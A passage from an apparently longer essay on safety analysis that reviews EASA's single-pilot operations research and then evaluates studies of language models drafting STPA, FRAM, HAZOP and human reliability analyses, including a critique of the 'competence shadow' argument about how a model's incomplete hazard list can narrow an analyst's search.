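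The second pilot also notices when the first is no longer fit to fly. EASA's *Report on pilot incapacitation management* treats the incapacitation of the pilot flying as one of the main hazards of the arrangement. Rutten and colleagues list signs that a colleague can notice, including illogical inputs, closing eyes, sweating and changes in skin colour, and add that the colleague can also ask questions. They found no single instrument that measures every form of incapacitation. Pilots would probably reject sensors attached to the body, and a system that monitors for odd inputs has little data during a long stretch of cruise when no inputs are needed.

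Much of this monitoring is a by-product of other work, as a nurse's awareness of a patient may be. The second pilot monitors the first just by sitting beside them, which no scheduled check reproduces. In a 1971 simulator study cited by the researchers, a colleague took an average of 90 seconds to detect subtle incapacitation. If cabin crew instead checked every 15 minutes and never missed an incapacitated pilot, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes. A brief visit could also miss subtle signs, and some cargo flights have no cabin crew.

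The simulator sessions provided evidence that the framework could not. One pilot who was alone during a medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the error lasted until the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Four in five crews reported high fatigue in one of the two experiments, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Crews also found it hard to work as a team again after one of them had been resting. The researchers caution that one of the experiments had few participants, and one wrong choice of airport isn't enough to estimate an error rate. But the case does show that the second pilot's check can matter when deciding where to land, as well as when operating the controls.

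In one experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the test did not cover a pilot who wakes to an emergency. The literature suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. The proposed procedure would keep the waking pilot out of decisions for a fixed period, but most participants in the other experiment found that hard to follow.

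The researchers also found that one pilot must take over while the other goes to the toilet, a function that a pilot's job description wouldn't normally include. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average, and the simulated periods alone lasted two and a half hours. The 2023 scenarios leave this function out, but the project covered it in a separate study of physiological needs. The final report treats a pilot who can't wait as incapacitated, at a time when the other pilot may still be half asleep.

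Losing a function does not always matter much. A resting pilot no longer overhears other aircraft on the radio, but earlier studies cited by Rutten and colleagues found that overheard messages add only a little to awareness of traffic in cruise, and that the chatter may interfere with mental work. A summary of the messages could therefore serve the returning pilot better than overhearing them would.

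The final report concludes that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", mainly because of incapacitation, cross-checking and the effects of waking. This means that evidence of equivalent safety is missing for the technology the researchers could examine. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes a similar conclusion about "the current cockpit design". IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, goes further and argues that automation can't make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. The research doesn't establish that, and the federation has an interest in keeping two pilots. EASA had already moved its own decision from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (January 2025).

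The 2023 framework has separate sections on unreliable air data, such as a false airspeed reading, and on a resting pilot who becomes incapacitated. Neither has its own entry among the scenarios assessed in 2025, which may be a gap in the assessment. Both should have one, because the final report describes wrong data that trigger no alert as among the hardest failures to detect, and many of its other scenarios rely on waking the resting pilot. Another of the project's reports may cover them, but someone reading only the final report would probably not notice the omission.

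## Tests of language models as assistants to the analyst

A hospital may not have time for interviews, observation and second analyses. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can list functions or hazards in minutes when given an instruction, or prompt. Whether this reduces omissions depends on what the model adds, what it leaves out and what the analyst stops looking for after reading its list. Researchers have mostly measured whether the output is correct.

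### The first trials

In 2023 Diemert and Weber tried "co-hazard analysis", in which a person and ChatGPT look for the causes of hazards together. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that 64% of ChatGPT's responses contained useful information. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes less than half of the output as correct. Both summaries of the study could be right, because a response can contain a useful idea alongside errors.

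In *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* (2025, first released in 2023), Qi, Zhao and colleagues applied STPA with ChatGPT to an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that the results were unreliable without human intervention. When Charalampidou and colleagues tried STPA with GPT-4 in 2024, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions.

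In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues had four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, complete a whole HAZOP from a piping diagram. They compared the worksheets with one that experts had prepared. Siddique reports that 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid, but credits the study to the wrong authors, so the figures need checking against the original.

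Much more capable models have since replaced these, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Whichever model is tested, the scoring method doesn't penalize missed hazards. A model that lists ten real hazards and nothing else scores 100%, even if the system has 90 more.

### Proposing functions and couplings in FRAM

In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, Sujan, Slater and Crumpton looked for ways a model could help an analyst, without expecting it to do the analysis alone. One of them knew how English hospitals arrange emergency CT scans. The team asked Google Bard, an early rival of ChatGPT, to list the functions between requesting a scan and reporting the result.

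Bard produced eight functions, but none covered moving the patient from the emergency department to the scanner. It added three (requesting a transfer, assigning a porter and transporting the patient) only after the analyst, who knew the work, pointed out the omission.

The analyst then asked for the six aspects of each function and found many that connected to nothing. When told to connect them all, Bard added background functions, but many aspects were still unconnected. Even when this request works, the model may supply a plausible source for an input, which leaves the analyst no reason to ask where the information came from. At the invented triage desk, the analyst asked the nurse that question because an input had no source.

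Bard attributed variation in the work mostly to errors, misunderstandings and failures to follow guidelines. It left out trade-offs the analyst knew about, such as a radiologist finishing a complicated report before looking at new requests. Bard's output improved when it was prompted to criticise the model as an experienced radiographer would, and it then mentioned staff shortages, anxious patients and scheduling that was less orderly than the diagram showed.

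In a second example, the team used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 to study how aircraft move around an airport. They wanted to understand runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be. ChatGPT listed 14 functions between an aircraft's landing and its next take-off. The list includes boarding passengers but omits letting arriving passengers off. More seriously, it puts take-off clearance before the taxi to the runway and omits waiting short of the runway until a controller allows the aircraft on.

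Sujan and colleagues had little experience of air traffic control, and they warn that an analyst who lacks knowledge of the field may miss gaps. They call their findings suggestive because they tried two scenarios and wrote the prompts by intuition.

### Completing STPA tables

STPA creates a lot of repetitive work, because the analyst considers four ways each control action could be unsafe. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. In their framework, people define the losses and hazards and draw the control diagram, then GPT-4o proposes entries for the remaining steps. They tested the framework on an aircraft braking system from the *STPA Handbook*, and annotators familiar with STPA judged the output.

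| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| 50 loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The results in the second row look too high. The prompt included hazards from other systems in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 loss scenarios concerned those hazards. In one of them, a communication error stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The annotators rated all 22 correct and useful, although the team had defined entries unrelated to the system or its surroundings as incorrect. If all 22 are incorrect, only 27 of the 50 scenarios (54%) are useful. The team also acknowledges that the handbook may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

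A smaller test gives better evidence that a model can find something people have missed. The researchers asked the model whether each of 75 pairs of hazards and losses belonged together. It agreed with the handbook on 66 pairs and proposed a link the handbook lacked for the other nine (counts calculated from their scores). At least one of the nine was a real omission from the handbook, which had not linked unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to radiation with physical injury to a patient or non-patient. However, the hazard and the loss were both already on the lists, so the model had found a missing link rather than a missing hazard.

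*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses ordinary software to prevent one kind of omission. The tool creates a slot for every combination of control action and type of failure, and the model must either fill the slot or explain why it doesn't apply. But the model writes the list of control actions freely, and an action missing from the list gets no slots. If the triage desk's diagram has five control actions but omits a sixth, moving a waiting patient up the queue, the tool fills 20 slots and the table looks complete, although four slots are missing.

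With models from five companies, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The measured agreement between models depended on how the researchers matched the entries. An early version compared identifiers and reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. For most kinds of entry, matching by meaning gave agreement 43 to 61 percentage points higher than matching by shared words. Models trained on similar text may share blind spots, as human analysts may.

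Stronger models seem to leave out less. Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse its own design and counted how many of 29 safety principles appeared in the results. A pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 covered 26, and a weaker pair covered 15. This was an easy test, since the tool's instructions contained the principles and the researchers checked for each one by searching for key phrases.

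### Drafting a task analysis and interviewing experts

Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, tested Claude Opus 4.1 on IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC's human reliability method. The model wrote two scenarios about a ruptured steam generator tube at a nuclear plant, using no plant documents, and then analysed them. Two experts in the method reviewed the analysis.

The plant details were mostly plausible, but the model skipped the narrative of events, the timeline and the task analysis. It also listed cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure as separate opportunities for failure, although operators alternate between the two and each affects the other. It used "teamwork" as a heading where the method has coordination between teams, a sign that it had mixed several methods. Including the manual in the prompt might have prevented some of these errors.

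Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, proposes stricter controls. Each step of the analysis specifies the inputs it needs, the sources the model may use and when the model must stop. The model must mark any claim without evidence as unsupported. General guidance can define a factor such as staffing, but it can't serve as evidence of how many people work at a particular plant. At the triage desk, a model under these rules would have to leave the performer of "watch waiting patients" blank until somebody found out who does it. Hildebrandt illustrates the proposal with a worked example but doesn't test it.

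Models can also analyse interviews that people have conducted. In *Comparison of human and AI-driven interview data analysis in industrial work context*, ChatGPT 5 Pro and two researchers with over 20 years' experience analysed interviews with five workers who had lifted loads with a crane. The key findings were largely the same. Using a model this way could save an analyst many hours, but a transcript contains only what the workers said in answer to questions the researchers had already chosen.

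Handing the interview itself to a language model seems riskier. *Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models* (van den Bent, Pernisch and Schlobach) studied ChatGPT as an interviewer and as a builder of ontologies, which are structured descriptions of the things in a field and how they relate. *Cognitive Task Analysis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Johnson, 2025) reports that the ontologies from ChatGPT's interviews lacked 20% to 30% of the categories that human interviewers had obtained. ChatGPT's interviews took 10 minutes and the human ones 35, so some of the categories may be missing because ChatGPT stopped early.

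Johnson also reports that 19% to 32% of the generated content was not in what the expert had said. For a hazard analyst this is worse than a short interview, because an invented function would appear to have an expert's authority. These figures are second-hand, and the setting is uncertain because Johnson describes the tasks as transport tasks, while a summary of the study by van den Bent and colleagues gives the test domain as the game Dungeons & Dragons.

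### Why a model may reproduce work-as-imagined

When a model drafts a list of functions from a hospital's procedures, its only information about that hospital describes work-as-imagined. Its training data also includes a lot of general text, but much of what organisations write about work is rules, manuals and training material, so the model is likely to reproduce the official version of the work. Bard's emphasis on guidelines and compliance fits this expectation, as does ChatGPT's airport list, which includes a protocol for almost every function.

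The expectation is easy to overstate, because models also learn from the many incident reports, memoirs, staff forums and studies of daily practice that describe work-as-done. Sujan and colleagues suggest that a model can combine accounts of practice from many hospitals, and they judged that Bard's combined account covered the main variations in the CT example. The response to the radiographer prompt also supports their suggestion.

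If an analyst asked what triage nurses do, a current model might well list reassessing waiting patients, because nurses and researchers have written about it. But the model would lack the local details, such as the nurse's reliance at this desk on a clear view of the chairs and a memory of when each patient arrived. Models may therefore help analysts more in finding common functions they have omitted than in correcting misidentified cues and performers, because cues and performers vary from place to place.

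Researchers could test this in a workplace where observers have recorded unwritten functions but not yet published them. They would give a model the written procedures and count how many of the observed functions it listed, and how many it listed that nobody performed. If it listed most of the observed functions and few that nobody performed, that would count against the expectation. Agreement with published studies would not count against it, because the model may have learned the answers from them.

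*Interviewing Silicon Experts* describes a procedure for questioning language models, prompted to play experts, about automated driving in the early stages of research. The models' answers can suggest questions to ask real drivers, but they don't replace the drivers' answers, because the models have no experience of driving.

### The competence shadow

A model can leave out hazards, and Siddique, an independent researcher, argues that its list can also reduce what the analyst finds. An analyst who reads a plausible but incomplete list may think of fewer hazards than one who starts without one. Siddique calls this narrowing the "competence shadow" and attributes it to four mechanisms. The values in the table are Siddique's, and the examples are invented.

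| Mechanism | Assumed effect | At the triage desk |
|---|---|---|
| The list frames what counts as a hazard | 80% of possible issues remain within reach | The analyst thinks about wrong measurements, not about the waiting room |
| Checking the list takes effort away from searching | 30% of effort goes to searching | The analyst spends an evening correcting 40 entries |
| An issue absent from the list seems doubtful | The analyst keeps 70% of such findings | The analyst drops "watch the room" as too minor |
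| Managers shorten the schedule | 60% of the time remains | The analyst gets two evenings at the desk instead of three |

Siddique supposes that a person working alone finds 85% of the safety issues and a model finds 65%. The four effects reduce the reviewer's chance of finding an issue that the model missed to

0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.086.

The model and reviewer together then find

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 0.68,

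or 68% of the issues, which is less than the person would have found alone.

The argument is theoretical. Siddique states that the values are illustrative and that researchers have not measured them in safety work. Multiplying the effects is also an assumption, although *The Competence Shadow* presents the compounding as a central finding. The mathematical model assumes, for example, that 30% of the effort gives 30% of the results, but an analyst probably finds the easiest issues first. It also assumes that the reviewer keeps every real issue on the language model's list.

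Siddique also makes an arithmetic error in calculating that a model must find at least 74% of the issues for a review of its list to match a person working alone. The published formula gives 84% with the same values. If the model finds 65%, the reviewer has to find 57% of the issues it missed to match a person working alone (0.20/0.35 ≈ 0.57). An experiment could directly measure the share of missed issues that reviewers find.

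Experiments on other tasks support parts of the argument. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts assigned topics to documents with and without a model's suggestions. They worked much faster with the suggestions but tended to anchor on them, and they often devised topics better tailored to the documents when they had none. Siddique also cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The students and mechanics who overlooked the pruned branches of a fault tree had no AI, so an incomplete list can probably narrow a search whether a person or a model writes it.

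Raeisdanaei and colleagues expect the opposite effect. They argue that a model can counteract an engineer's confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that a design is safe. This is plausible too, particularly for an analyst who has worked on the same system for years. Neither they nor Siddique compared analysts working with and without a model on the same hazard analysis.

### Which list should come first

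Siddique's formulas also cover other ways of dividing the work. If the model only formats documents and checks standards, the estimate is 84%, slightly below the 85% for a person working alone. The table compares three arrangements in which the model contributes hazards.

| Order of work | Siddique's estimate | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first, then a person reviews | 68% | Fast | The model's list narrows the person's search |
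| Person first, then the model looks for gaps | 90% | The person searches without seeing the model's list | The model keeps to the person's way of dividing the task |
| Separate lists, merged afterwards | 88% | Neither list influences the other | Merging takes time, and both lists may lack the same items |

These figures are not enough to decide whether the person should go first or work separately. The 88% assumes three human analysts, while the other two figures assume one. With one analyst, the same formula gives 84%, less than the 85% that person would find alone. This is impossible, since merging a second list only adds items. The error arises because the formula allows for blind spots that everybody shares and the 85% does not. Without shared blind spots, one person and one model working separately would find 1 − 0.15 × 0.35 ≈ 95%. The 90% for putting the person first also leaves out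 time pressure, although Siddique expects it to affect the person's initial analysis.

The experiments with anchoring and fault trees therefore give a stronger reason to delay the model's list than the percentages do. The main reason to start with the model is speed, which matters most when the analyst doesn't know the field. Even then, a list of basic terms and a summary of the equipment would prepare the analyst for the first interview without suggesting what the functions are.

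An analyst can also combine the two slower arrangements by using a model in separate sessions. In one session, the model lists the functions from the documents without seeing the analyst's list. In the other, it receives the analyst's list and looks for gaps. Unlike a human colleague, it does the second job without remembering the first. The analyst should finish the observations and write a list before opening either result.

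The analyst can then compare the two lists and ask the staff about each difference. A function that only the analyst listed may be work that isn't written down, or a misunderstanding. If only the model listed a function, it may be rare work that didn't come up during the visits, a written duty that nobody performs, or an invention. As with lists made by two people, the analyst can't tell from the overlap how many functions are missing from both.

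Matching entries also need checking. If the model writes "reassess waiting patients every 30 minutes" and the analyst writes "nurse watches the room", a quick merge might keep the model's wording because it is more precise. The merged list would then omit the watching that happens between scheduled checks. The man with stomach pain changed during one of those intervals, and the nurse noticed because the desk faced the chairs.
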